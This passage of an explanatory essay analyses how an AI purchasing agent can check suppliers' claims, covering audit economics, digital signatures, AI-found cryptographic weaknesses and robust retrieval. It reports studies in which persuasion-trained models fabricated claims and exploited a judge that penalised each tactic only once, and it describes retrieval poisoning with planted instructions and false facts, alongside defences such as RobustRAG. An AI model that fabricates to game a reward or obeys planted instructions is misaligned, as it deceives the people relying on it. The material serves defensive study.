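| 9 | 10% | 5% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5% |

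Without penalties, if a forgery costs 1% of the value of a sale, an agent must catch more than 99% of forgeries to stop fabrication. A penalty worth nine sales lowers that threshold to 9.9%. The agent doesn't need any skill at recognising forgeries, because the issuer confirms whether the evidence is genuine.

### What a supplier has to lose

The penalty only works if someone can collect it. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) studies people who claim shares of a limited resource and finds the same kind of formula, in which the necessary audit probability is the gain from lying divided by the gain plus the sanction. If the sanction can't exceed what an audited claimant would otherwise receive, audits can't fall below a minimum rate even under the harshest rule. An unreliable supplier is due nothing once the agent knows the truth, so withholding what it is due doesn't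 penalize it. The result on audits in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) also depends on fines that the regulator can enforce and collect.

The supplier therefore needs something else to lose, such as a deposit that the buyer can claim, assets that a court can seize, or future business with the same buyer. A supplier that expects to make nine more sales to this buyer has a *P* of about 9, even without a court.

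A seller that can abandon its name and return under a new one has none of these. If forging is also free, *P* and *c* are both zero, and every unreliable supplier will try to forge a certificate. An agent that audits 10% of certificates and buys from everyone it doesn't catch lets through 54 of the 60 forgeries and loses 0.14 per supplier before paying for the audits.

The agent may not be able to afford to audit everything either. Suppose an audit costs 0.1, a tenth of what a good purchase brings in. If each unreliable supplier sends one forgery, the agent pays for 100 audits and still earns 0.30 per supplier. If each sends six forgeries under different names, the agent must audit 400 certificates, which costs as much as the 40 good purchases earn. Sampling therefore fails when senders are anonymous and disposable, and full auditing also fails when there are enough of them. Requiring a deposit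 or identifying senders would change this.

Buyers can also increase what a forger has to lose by sharing what they find. Take the forged certificate that costs as much as ten sales bring in and goes to fifty buyers. With no further penalty, buyers who check only for themselves must each audit with probability 80% to make the forgery unprofitable. If they all share their findings before anyone orders, one audit can stop all fifty sales, so a probability of about 3.2% each is enough. But each buyer then has a reason to leave the checking to others. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) includes this effect in its model of receivers who share results.

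Large penalties take more effort to impose, because people fight harder against them and the authority has to take more care not to punish the innocent. *Optimal Tax Enforcement* (McCubbin, 2004), a review written at the US Treasury, explains that the best policy in economic models is often an enormous penalty with almost no audits, because the models assume that audits are costly and penalties are free to impose. The review cites research by the economist Andreoni in which harsher penalties reduced crime directly but also lowered conviction rates, which cancelled the benefit.

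Audit mistakes are a particular problem for the purchasing agent. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns 2% of genuine certificates. If forgery is free and the agent audits at the lowest rate that deters it, an honest supplier loses 0.02 sales on average, whatever the penalty, because a larger penalty allows fewer audits. But with *P* = 9, one honest supplier in 500 loses the equivalent of ten sales, and with *P* = 99, one in 5,000 loses the equivalent of a hundred, which could bankrupt a small firm.

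### Why an agent might skip its audits

Economists have studied audits of this kind since *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In one reading of Townsend's model, an entrepreneur knows how well a project did, but an investor can find out only through a costly audit. If repayments depended on the entrepreneur's word, the entrepreneur would always report the result that required the smallest payment. Without an audit, the repayment therefore has to be a fixed amount. The investor needs to audit only when the entrepreneur asks to pay less than that. An ordinary loan works this way, with bankruptcy as the audit.

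Townsend shows that auditing such requests at random can be better for both sides than auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit keeps the entrepreneur honest at a lower cost. The purchasing agent's audits have the same structure. The agent audits only suppliers that show a certificate, since a supplier gains nothing by admitting it has none.

In Townsend's model, both sides agree on the audits beforehand and use a random device that both know about. Without such an arrangement, the purchasing agent has trouble committing to audits. Suppose *P* is 9, forging is free, and an audit costs 0.1. If suppliers believe that the agent will audit slightly more than 10% of certificates, none of them forges. The agent then audits about 4 of the 40 certificates and earns about 0.396 per supplier, almost the full 0.40. But every audit finds a genuine certificate, so an agent that considers each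 order separately will correctly conclude that the next audit isn't worth 0.1.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) notes the same feature in its own model, where the decision-maker commits to spending resources on checks even though it will never catch anyone lying. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) call such announced audits "empty threats", because once the tax returns are in, the tax authority would rather change its policy, and taxpayers know it.

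If suppliers expect the agent to skip its audits, some of them start forging again. An audit uses up 0.1 and saves the agent 1 when the certificate is false, so it is worthwhile only if at least 10% of certificates are false. In equilibrium, exactly 10% are false, so the agent does equally well whether or not it audits. It audits 10% of certificates, which makes unreliable suppliers indifferent about forging. Out of every 100 suppliers, 40 show genuine certificates and about 4.4 show forged ones, and the agent earns about 0.356 per supplier.

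| Arrangement | False certificates | Agent earns per supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is bound to audit just over 10% | 0 | 0.396 |
| Agent isn't bound | 10% | 0.356 |
| Agent isn't bound, penalty rises to 99 | 10% | 0.356 |
| Agent isn't bound, audits cost only 0.01 | 1% | 0.396 |
| Agent isn't bound, but it receives the penalties | 1% | 0.396 |

If an agent can't commit to an audit policy, a harsher penalty lets it audit less often but doesn't reduce the share of false certificates, which stays at the level where the agent is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. Making suppliers more honest doesn't reduce that share either. If half of the unreliable suppliers would never forge anything, the other half forge twice as often. *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (1983) has the corresponding result for taxes: as the fraction of strategic taxpayers rises,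 each of them cheats less, and total compliance stays the same.

Even so, the lack of commitment reduces this agent's earnings by only a tenth, and without audits it would have earned nothing. The loss can be larger in other settings. In the contracts that Khalil studies in *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997), a principal who can't commit also has to audit more often than one who can.

### Ways to keep the promise

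Letting the agent keep the penalties restores almost all of the value, because each audit that finds a forgery then brings in 9 as well as saving 1. Keeping the penalties also gives the agent a reason to accuse honest suppliers, so someone independent would have to confirm each finding.

Another solution is to let someone else decide on the audits. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as with full commitment by handing its audit policy to a manager and paying that manager according to publicly observable totals. A company could similarly pay a separate department to audit a set share of certificates, whether or not it finds anything. But the department has to be hard to bribe. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that an auditor can be useless if suppliers can easily compromise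 its independence, no matter how severe the penalties for fraud are.

Software makes this kind of commitment easier. An ordinary program outside the language model can draw a random number for each certificate to decide whether to audit it, and hold the order until any audit is complete, as CaMeL's interpreter holds a payment. The program keeps auditing even after a hundred clean results. Suppliers still have to believe that the program is running and that the agent can't switch it off, and they must not be able to predict the draws. A company could publish its audit records to convince them.

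### What to do when the checks run out

Some budgets won't stretch to every certificate that deserves an audit. The agent then has to decide on the evidence it has. If it is right about a supplier with probability *p*, gains *G* from a good purchase and loses *L* on a bad one, buying is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

With the usual payoffs, where a good purchase gains 1 and a bad one loses 1, the agent has to be more than 50% sure that a purchase is good before buying. If a bad purchase would cost nine times what a good one gains, perhaps because a faulty valve could stop a factory, the agent has to be more than 90% sure.

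The audit probability has to reflect what suppliers know about the audit budget. If the agent audits the first ten certificates each morning and then stops, forgers will arrive in the afternoon. Its excellent morning results are no evidence about the afternoon's certificates, whose holders may be reliable only 40% of the time. Spreading the audits randomly over the day avoids this.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) presents a design for systems of several AI agents. One agent proposes an action and lists the claims that support it. With some probability, a validator with a limited number of checks audits a random selection of those claims. If an audit is due but the validator has no checks left, it treats the result as inconclusive and rejects the action.

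When a validator checks only some claims, a supplier that makes more false claims is also more likely to be penalized. If the validator checks two of ten claims at random, it has a 20% chance of selecting a false claim when there is one and a 53% chance when there are three. However, the checks in this design mostly test whether claims have the right form and agree with each other, and a careful forger can pass such tests.

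Which cases get checked also matters. Lukyanov and Safaryan use a formula in which *p* is how sure the agent is. When gains and losses are equal, a perfect check is worth the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 when the agent is 50% sure and only 0.05 when it is 95% sure. If a check costs 0.1, the agent should check suppliers about whom it is between 10% and 90% sure. But if it never checked the convincing cases, a forger could avoid checks just by being convincing, so the agent should still audit some of those cases at random.

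Cheaper checks can leave the agent worse informed, as with the supplier's demand forecast. Lukyanov and Safaryan find that this can happen even when the receiver only has to accept or reject, if the sender has to pay for the evidence it provides. When checks become cheaper, the sender stops providing evidence, and the receiver checks more often but ends up knowing less. For example, a supplier that pays for genuine laboratory tests might cut them back once its customers can check for themselves.

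An agent can also lower the threshold by choosing actions that it can undo. If a third party holds the payment until the goods pass inspection, for example, a bad purchase might cost the agent 0.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 9%, well below the prior of 40%, so the agent can buy from all 100 suppliers without reading any certificates. It earns 0.34 per supplier, nearly as much as it earned by auditing without commitment. Unreliable suppliers also gain less from such a sale, so fewer of them would forge certificates.

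Inspection works only if it reveals the problem before payment. A valve that will fail after a year passes inspection, and a supplier can fill a small trial order perfectly to win a large one.

### Language models with a checking budget

*Verification Required* tests language models in a game called MixTalk. One model plays a job applicant, a medical insurance claimant or a used-car seller. It knows 12 or 24 facts about its case and writes a message in which it can lie or leave things out. A second model reads the message and estimates all the facts. Tools can check half of the facts, but the second model has a limited budget for checks. The first model incurs a penalty if a reliable check contradicts an explicit claim.

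Five models played both roles against each other, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. These are the results for the smaller game.

| Model | Score as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Score as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
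| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Good senders were often poor receivers. Kimi was the best sender in this game but the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was the worst sender but the second-best receiver. This may not be a general pattern, since there were only five models and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

GPT-4.1 mini, the only model without a reasoning mode, had by far the worst score as a receiver. Its final estimates were about as accurate as everyone else's, but it spent two to four times as much on checks to get there. The reasoning models' advantage was therefore mostly in deciding what was worth checking. (GPT-4.1 mini may also have needed the extra checks to reach the same accuracy.)

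Even the strong models could have scored much higher. *Verification Required* defines an agent's regret as the gap between its score and the best score that any of the five models in the tournament achieved in the same game. It averages this gap over games against the opponent where the gap was widest. For strong agents, the result was roughly 15% to 50%. The true gap could be larger, because a perfect player might have done better than all five models.

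The penalty and the checks affected how senders behaved. When the researchers removed both and made claims free, a Grok sender facing a GPT-5 mini receiver fabricated and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's accuracy fell. When the receiver instead saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but the sender left out more of the unfavourable facts. Audits that punish false certificates can't easily punish a supplier for never mentioning a failed test.

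The researchers also added a short strategy guide and a spending cap to Grok's prompt. The guide, based on past games, listed how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim and how much they had spent. In the larger game, Grok spent 19% less on checks without becoming less accurate. Its score rose by 6.5% and its regret fell by 24%. In the smaller game, its score rose by less than 1%.

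These gains might not last against senders that can adapt. The researchers replayed the senders' original messages, so no sender could respond to the new strategy. A sender that learned which claims the agent skips under the guide would put its lies there, so such a guide should include some random checks.

### How language models weigh evidence and persuade

An agent that has run out of checks needs a reasonable estimate of how likely a supplier is to be reliable. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely six models follow Bayes' rule. They gave each model evidence from historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey in three instalments and asked for a verdict after each. The evidence for conviction sometimes came first and sometimes last.

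The larger models' probabilities roughly matched those given by Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' were noisier. The order of the evidence should not have mattered, since the full set was the same, but it affected every model's verdicts, even when the model was prompted to use Bayes' rule. The models convicted more often when the evidence against the defendant came first, because they tended to discount weaker evidence that arrived later. A supplier could exploit this by sending its best documents first, without forging anything.

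Training can reduce some of these errors. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to follow stated rules for updating beliefs, including some designed to depart from Bayes' rule. Before training, the models' answers differed from the prescribed probability by 0.24 to 0.28 on average, an error that could easily move an agent's estimate across a threshold of one half. After training, the average error was 0.17 to 0.23.

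More capable senders are also more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models argue for a claim to the same small receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, which reported its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 moved that opinion by 1.27 points on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04, GPT-4o by 0.62, and the four Llama, Mistral and Qwen models by 0.23 to 0.44. These are all older models, and the receiver stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether senders improve faster than receivers.

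The number of rounds made a large difference. When limited to one message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points. A purchasing agent might therefore protect itself with little effort by letting suppliers submit their documents once and not replying. This may help some models more than others, since a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B, another small receiver, by 1.48 points.

A supplier could also train its sales agent to be more persuasive. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to play the prosecutor in Old Bailey cases, rewarding them only for raising a juror model's probability of guilt. With a juror that started at 10%, the two models raised that probability by an average of 49 and 37 percentage points before training, and both raised it by 86 points afterwards. Fabricated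 claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Training against this sceptical juror also produced more frequent fabrication than training against a neutral one, so scepticism without checks may encourage a sender to lie more.

Wei and colleagues then added a penalty. A judge model examined every case and deducted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic it found. This reduced the number of such tactics by more than half, but the models became less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts, possibly because the judge counted each tactic only once per case. A model that had already fabricated one claim could therefore fabricate five more without losing any more reward. A buyer can avoid this by making the penalty grow with the number of false claims.

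Teaching the models to recognise their own fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before because those tactics still earned more reward. If a supplier trained its sales agent on profits, the training would automatically account for penalties, unless the supplier could avoid them by changing its name.

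## What does proof of origin add?

An agent that asks the issuer about a certificate gets a reliable answer but has to wait and pay for it. A *digital signature* puts the issuer's confirmation in the document, so the agent can check every certificate in a fraction of a second at almost no cost.

The issuer generates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the *private key*, secret and publishes the other, the *public key*. To sign a certificate, the issuer's software computes a *hash*, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the text. It then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. The agent computes the hash of the certificate it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key. Working out the private key from the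 public one should take too much computing time to be feasible.

The agent also has to know whose public key it is using, because an unreliable supplier could generate its own pair of keys and call itself a certification board. A *certification authority* solves this by signing a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular issuer. The agent's software comes with a list of trusted authorities, called roots, so it can follow the chain of signatures from the certificate back to one of them. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reduces the whole check to confirming that the hash matches the file and that the signing key leads back to a trusted root.

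The chain proves only what the authority checked. According to C2PA, a standards body for signed media, an authority on the web confirms that the applicant controls a domain name. A supplier that registers an official-sounding domain can therefore get a valid key for it. The agent needs to learn which issuers to trust from its own company's records, not from a link on the supplier's page.

### What a forgery costs without the key

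Anyone can easily copy a reliable supplier's signed certificate, and the signature on the copy is still valid. The certificate therefore has to name its holder, and the agent has to make sure it is dealing with that holder, for example by paying only into the bank account named in the certificate.

With that check in place, an unreliable supplier has to steal the key, corrupt the issuer or break the cryptography to fabricate a certificate. If each of these costs more than a sale brings in, the fabrication cost *c* is above 1. Every certificate is then genuine, and the agent earns the full 0.40 per supplier, compared with 0 when *c* is below 1. Small and large models benefit equally because an ordinary program performs the check.

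For someone who has the key, though, each further forgery is free. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva include in their threat model an attacker who compromises a signing key on a budget of less than $50,000, a figure they assume rather than measure. If a stolen key costs $50,000 and a sale brings in $1,000, *c* falls from 50 for a single sale to 0.1 if the thief makes 500 sales before anyone notices. The protection therefore also depends on how quickly the issuer can cancel a stolen key and whether agents check for cancellations.

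A signature doesn't make the issuer impartial either. The trade association that certified 40 reliable and 40 unreliable suppliers could sign all 80 certificates. The suppliers it rejected could no longer forge a certificate, so there would be 80 sales instead of none, but the agent would still earn 0.

### Files, websites, devices and tools

Signatures can protect other evidence too, and what they prove depends on who signs and when.

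| Signed item | What a successful check proves | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Media file or document | Nobody has changed the file or its recorded history since the signer signed it | What the file shows or states |
| Data from a website | The server for that domain sent the data | Whatever the site's owner wrote |
| Output of a camera sensor or server chip | A genuine device captured these pixels or ran this program | The scene in front of the camera, or the data given to the program |
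| Tool output | The tool's operator issued this output | The answer, if the tool or its sources are wrong |

For media files, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program attaches a Content Credential, a signed record of where the file came from, how it has changed and whether AI played a part. C2PA says this record can't show whether the content is true. The record can also include statements that the signer gathered from elsewhere and doesn't vouch for.

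C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "valid" credentials, which are intact but may come from an unknown signer, from "trusted" ones, whose signer is on C2PA's list. An agent that accepted any valid credential would accept one signed by a forger. The standard covers PDFs as well as photos, video and sound, so an issuer could use it for certificates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo taken with their camera app, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

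An agent that opens a web page itself usually gets proof of origin automatically. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a browser uses a digital signature to check that it has reached the authentic site, after which the browser and the site encrypt their traffic with a shared key. Most websites now work this way.

The proof is good only for the party that made the connection. A supplier that visits its bank's website holds the same key as the bank, so it could have invented the whole exchange, and its saved copy of the page proves nothing to a buyer. Protocols such as TLSNotary prevent this by splitting the key between the supplier and a second party while the data arrive. They seem to be much less common than ordinary secure connections. The purchasing agent can often avoid needing them by checking the issuer's public register itself.

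Devices can sign too. In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) explains that the camera sensor signs the pixels before the phone's operating system receives them, so malicious software can't replace them. Apple also supplies one timestamp from before the photo and one from after it, so the photo must have been taken between those two times. Apple criticises C2PA-based systems for adding their signature later, when someone may already have tampered with the image.

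A supplier could still use this camera to deceive a buyer. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, praises the engineering and notes that it doesn't rely on location data, which protects photographers. Without location data, however, a supplier could photograph another company's factory and claim it as its own. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that someone could photograph a screen. According to Gregory, Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the company's fraud checks look for this. If they don't, a supplier could photograph an AI-generated image of a factory and get a genuine signature for almost nothing.

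Some server chips can similarly sign a record of which program they are running, and large cloud companies rent out machines with this feature. The record doesn't show that the program received true data. But a buyer could use it to convince suppliers that its random audit program is running, which would make the threat of an audit more credible.

A secure connection usually protects tool outputs on their way to an agent, but not afterwards, when they may pass through other agents or sit in memory for weeks. If the tool's operator signed each output together with the question and the time, any later reader could check where it came from and that nobody had changed it. The signature wouldn't make the answer right, since a search tool can sign results that include a forged page. Signed tool outputs don't yet seem to be common.

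### An issuer that the sender can sometimes influence

A laboratory's signature proves that the laboratory issued a report, but the supplier may have pressured the laboratory before it signed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this situation. The sender announces how an institution will produce a report. The institution does as announced with some probability, which the paper calls its credibility. Otherwise the sender secretly chooses what to report. The receiver sees the report without knowing which happened.

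Their example is a head of state who commissions a report from a central bank to attract investment, but the numbers also work for a supplier that commissions tests of a new valve. The valve is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent can place a large order, a small order or none. If the valve is good, the agent earns 1 from a large order and 3/4 from a small one. If it is bad, the agent loses 1 on a large order and 1/4 on a small one. So the agent places a large order if it is at least 75% sure that the valve is good, a small order if it is at least 25% but less than 75% sure, and otherwise none. (At exactly 25% or 75%, two choices are equally good for the agent, and it is assumed to pick the larger order.) The supplier wants the largest order it can get, and a large order is worth twice as much to it as a small one.

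If the laboratory is fully credible, the supplier does best by choosing a test that passes 3/4 of good valves and 1/4 of bad ones. A pass leaves the agent 75% sure that the valve is good, so it places a large order. After a fail, the agent is 25% sure and still places a small order. It earns 1/4 on average, the same as if it had placed a small order without any report.

Now suppose that the credibility is only 2/3. The same test no longer persuades the agent. If a pass led to a large order, the supplier would report a pass whenever it controlled the report, so a pass would leave the agent only 62.5% sure that the valve is good. The supplier has to commission a perfect test instead. A bad valve then passes only when the supplier interferes, which happens a third of the time, so the agent is again exactly 75% sure after a pass. After a fail, the agent knows that the valve is bad and orders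 nothing. The agent's average earnings rise to 1/3.

| Laboratory's credibility | Agent earns | Average order (large = 2, small = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| just below 2/3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

When credibility is below 2/3, passing even a perfect test can't convince the agent to place a large order. The supplier then does best to reveal nothing, and the agent goes back to placing small orders blindly. A slight drop in credibility from 2/3 therefore hurts both of them.

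The agent gained from weaker credibility because, under the fully credible report, a failed test still left a 25% chance that the valve was good. With weaker credibility, the supplier had to remove that uncertainty to keep its passes believable. Weaker credibility can't help the agent this way with the trade association's certificates, since a supplier without one is already certain to be unreliable. If the association could sometimes override its own rule, it would make the official rule stricter to compensate, and the agent would still earn 0. If the association's credibility fell below 1/3, the agent would stop buying, and the 40 reliable suppliers would lose their sales.

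Weaker credibility also hurts the agent when the issuer normally reports everything truthfully. Suppose an honest issuer certifies only reliable suppliers, but each unreliable supplier has a one-in-three chance of corrupting the process. Then 20 of the 60 unreliable suppliers get a signed certificate, and the agent's earnings fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

### When AI finds weaknesses in the mathematics

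In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a private key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack affected no signatures in real use.

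An attack on a widely used signature scheme would be worse than a stolen key. Finding the attack might cost $100,000 once, and the attacker could then forge signatures from every issuer that used the scheme. An issuer can cancel and replace a stolen key, but a new key for the broken scheme would be just as weak. A more intelligent agent couldn't spot the forgeries from their signatures, because a signature made with a recovered key is mathematically as valid as the issuer's own.

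On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected algorithms or explained whether the findings weaken or completely break them.

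A purchasing agent therefore can't tell whether the signatures it checks are among those affected. C2PA credentials still use older signature schemes, but C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, once common software libraries support it well.

AI has also found possible weaknesses in the mathematics behind the replacements. In November, Anthropic shared a method that a quantum computer could use to attack some problems of the type ML-DSA relies on. The companies say this is unrelated to the December findings. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that against the current standards the new method needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice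 cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now. Ryan and the outside cryptographers both expect researchers to try to improve the attack.

CIRG recommends designing systems so that users can replace a signature scheme quickly, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. If the agent accepts a certificate only when signatures from two such schemes are valid, a forger has to break both schemes. Old certificates need separate protection, since someone who breaks a scheme in 2030 could forge a certificate dated 2026. The agent can guard against this by keeping its own copies of the certificates it has checked, or by relying on timestamps that a third party signed with a different scheme.

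Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world is now choosing its new schemes. In the best case, the schemes that survive these attacks will deserve more confidence.

### Honest sources that can't sign

As more reliable suppliers sign their evidence, a missing signature becomes more suspicious. If a share *s* of reliable suppliers sign and no unreliable supplier can, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio, reliable to unreliable, of 1 − *s*. This ratio falls from 0.9 at *s* = 0.1, where a missing signature barely counts against the supplier, to 0.1 at *s* = 0.9, where it counts heavily.

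Suppose that 60 of every 100 suppliers are reliable, instead of the usual 40. Without any evidence, the agent buys from everyone and earns an average of 0.20 per supplier. Then half of the reliable suppliers start signing. Of the 70 that don't sign, 30 are reliable and 40 are not, so the agent stops buying from them. It now buys only from the 30 that sign, which raises its average to 0.30 across all 100 suppliers. But the other 30 reliable suppliers lose all their sales, although their products haven't changed. If only a tenth of the reliable suppliers could sign, the agent would still do best to buy from everyone.

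In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust media without credentials, and says it does not intend to create two tiers of media. But in its deployment guide, it tells readers to treat such content cautiously. Credentials also disappear for innocent reasons, such as when someone takes a screenshot or re-exports a file with software that removes them. An agent should therefore penalise a missing signature much less on an image from social media than on a certificate received directly from an issuer that always signs.

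Some people can sign but have good reasons not to. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can lower trust in a file, and notes that C2PA's own documents acknowledge risks to privacy and free speech. A photographer documenting police violence may be in danger if a signature can be traced to their phone. Apple's design reduces this risk by putting the same Apple signature on every Reference Image and letting Apple revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer. The drawback is that buyers can't identify the sender to penalise them.

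Small suppliers may have an easier option, which is for the issuer to sign the certificate and name the supplier's bank account in it. The supplier then doesn't need a key, a special camera or new software. It still has to pay for the issuer's inspection, and the agent can't tell a reliable firm that can't afford an inspection from a firm that would fail it.

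## Do several sources help?

If the purchasing agent doubts one report, it can look for others. Suppose it finds three reports that call a supplier reliable, and that an honest report of this kind is right 80% of the time. One honest report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three authors investigated independently, the agent can multiply the ratios to get 64. If the reports share an origin, multiplying counts the same evidence more than once.

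| Origin of the three favourable reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the supplier is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent investigations | 64 | 98% |
| Two independent investigations and one report by the supplier | 16 | 91% |
| One investigation that two other sites copied | 4 | 73% |
| All three by the supplier | 1 | 40% |

Usually the agent won't know which row it is in. Even a 10% chance that all the reports copy a single investigation lowers the ratio for three of them from 64 to about 20, and the probability to 93%. A fourth agreeing report barely changes the probability, and further ones lower it. With thirty, it is back to 73%, the same as for one report. Thirty independent investigations of a reliable supplier, each right 80% of the time, should include about six that got it wrong, so perfect agreement suggests copying, and a few negative reports can make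 the positive ones more believable.

### One sender with many names

A supplier can register ten web addresses, have a language model write each site in a different style, and make the sites cite each other. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The agent can look for signs of a common owner, such as sites that all appeared in the same week or repeat the same odd mistake, but a careful forger can avoid these. It is safer for the agent to consider how hard each source would be to fake. A web page costs almost nothing to make, whereas a customer with ten years of published accounts is very hard to invent.

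Suppose the agent can't tell the sources apart and believes the majority. This works as long as fewer than half of the sources are false. For numbers, the equivalent is to take the median. If seven honest sites list a valve's lifespan as about 10 years and three fake ones list it as 100, the average is about 37 years, but the median stays within the range of the honest estimates. The fakes can still push it towards the top of that range. Once more than half of the sites are fake, the forger can set the median to any value.

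Both rules work only if the number of false sources is limited, but the forger chooses that number. Eight fake pages outvote seven honest ones and, at 0.01 of a sale each, cost 0.08 of a sale in total. For a little-known product with two honest pages, the forger needs only three fakes.

### Answering from each source separately

Researchers have built voting into *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system retrieves passages and a language model answers from them. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one malicious passage can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combining the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For open questions,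 one version counts how many answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords.

Because each passage has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues can show that, for some questions, the final answer will be right whatever an attacker writes. With one malicious passage out of ten, this guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model and method. With five malicious passages out of ten, it covered none. The attacks the researchers tried did less damage than the worst case. On one set of short-answer questions, the guarantee covered 38%, but the system answered 72% correctly under these attacks. Without the defence, the same model got at most 16% right. Generating the separate answers made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

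The malicious passages must be fewer than the *useful* honest ones, which is stricter than requiring them to be a minority. If four of ten search results are irrelevant and three are honest and useful, three fakes equal the useful ones in number. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person couldn't answer reliably from such passages alone.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) also start with a separate answer from each document, but then test every pair for contradictions. They keep the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the one with higher-ranked search results wins. With a perfect contradiction test, this removes every malicious document as long as fewer than half are malicious. If the test sometimes errs, the proof applies only when at most a fifth are malicious, and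 it gives a high probability of success only when there are many documents.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini correctly answered questions about recent news using ten documents, one of which contained a planted instruction. Results were similar for planted false facts.

| Method | No attack | Attack in the top result | Attack in the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
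| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Shen and colleagues rely on search rankings because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to, because attackers can manipulate rankings too. Xiang and colleagues' view seems safer for a purchasing agent, since the top result for a small supplier's name is often the supplier's own website.

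A sender can also write forgeries that agree with each other and closely resemble honest documents. To catch such forgeries, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose *RAGSentinel*, which feeds each document to a separate language model, measures how it changes the model's internal state, and discards documents whose effect is far from the majority's. They prove that only honest documents remain if fewer than half are malicious and the malicious ones stand apart from the honest ones in the model's internal state. They don't claim that every false document stands apart, and a forged certificate that copies a genuine one word for word except for the name might not.

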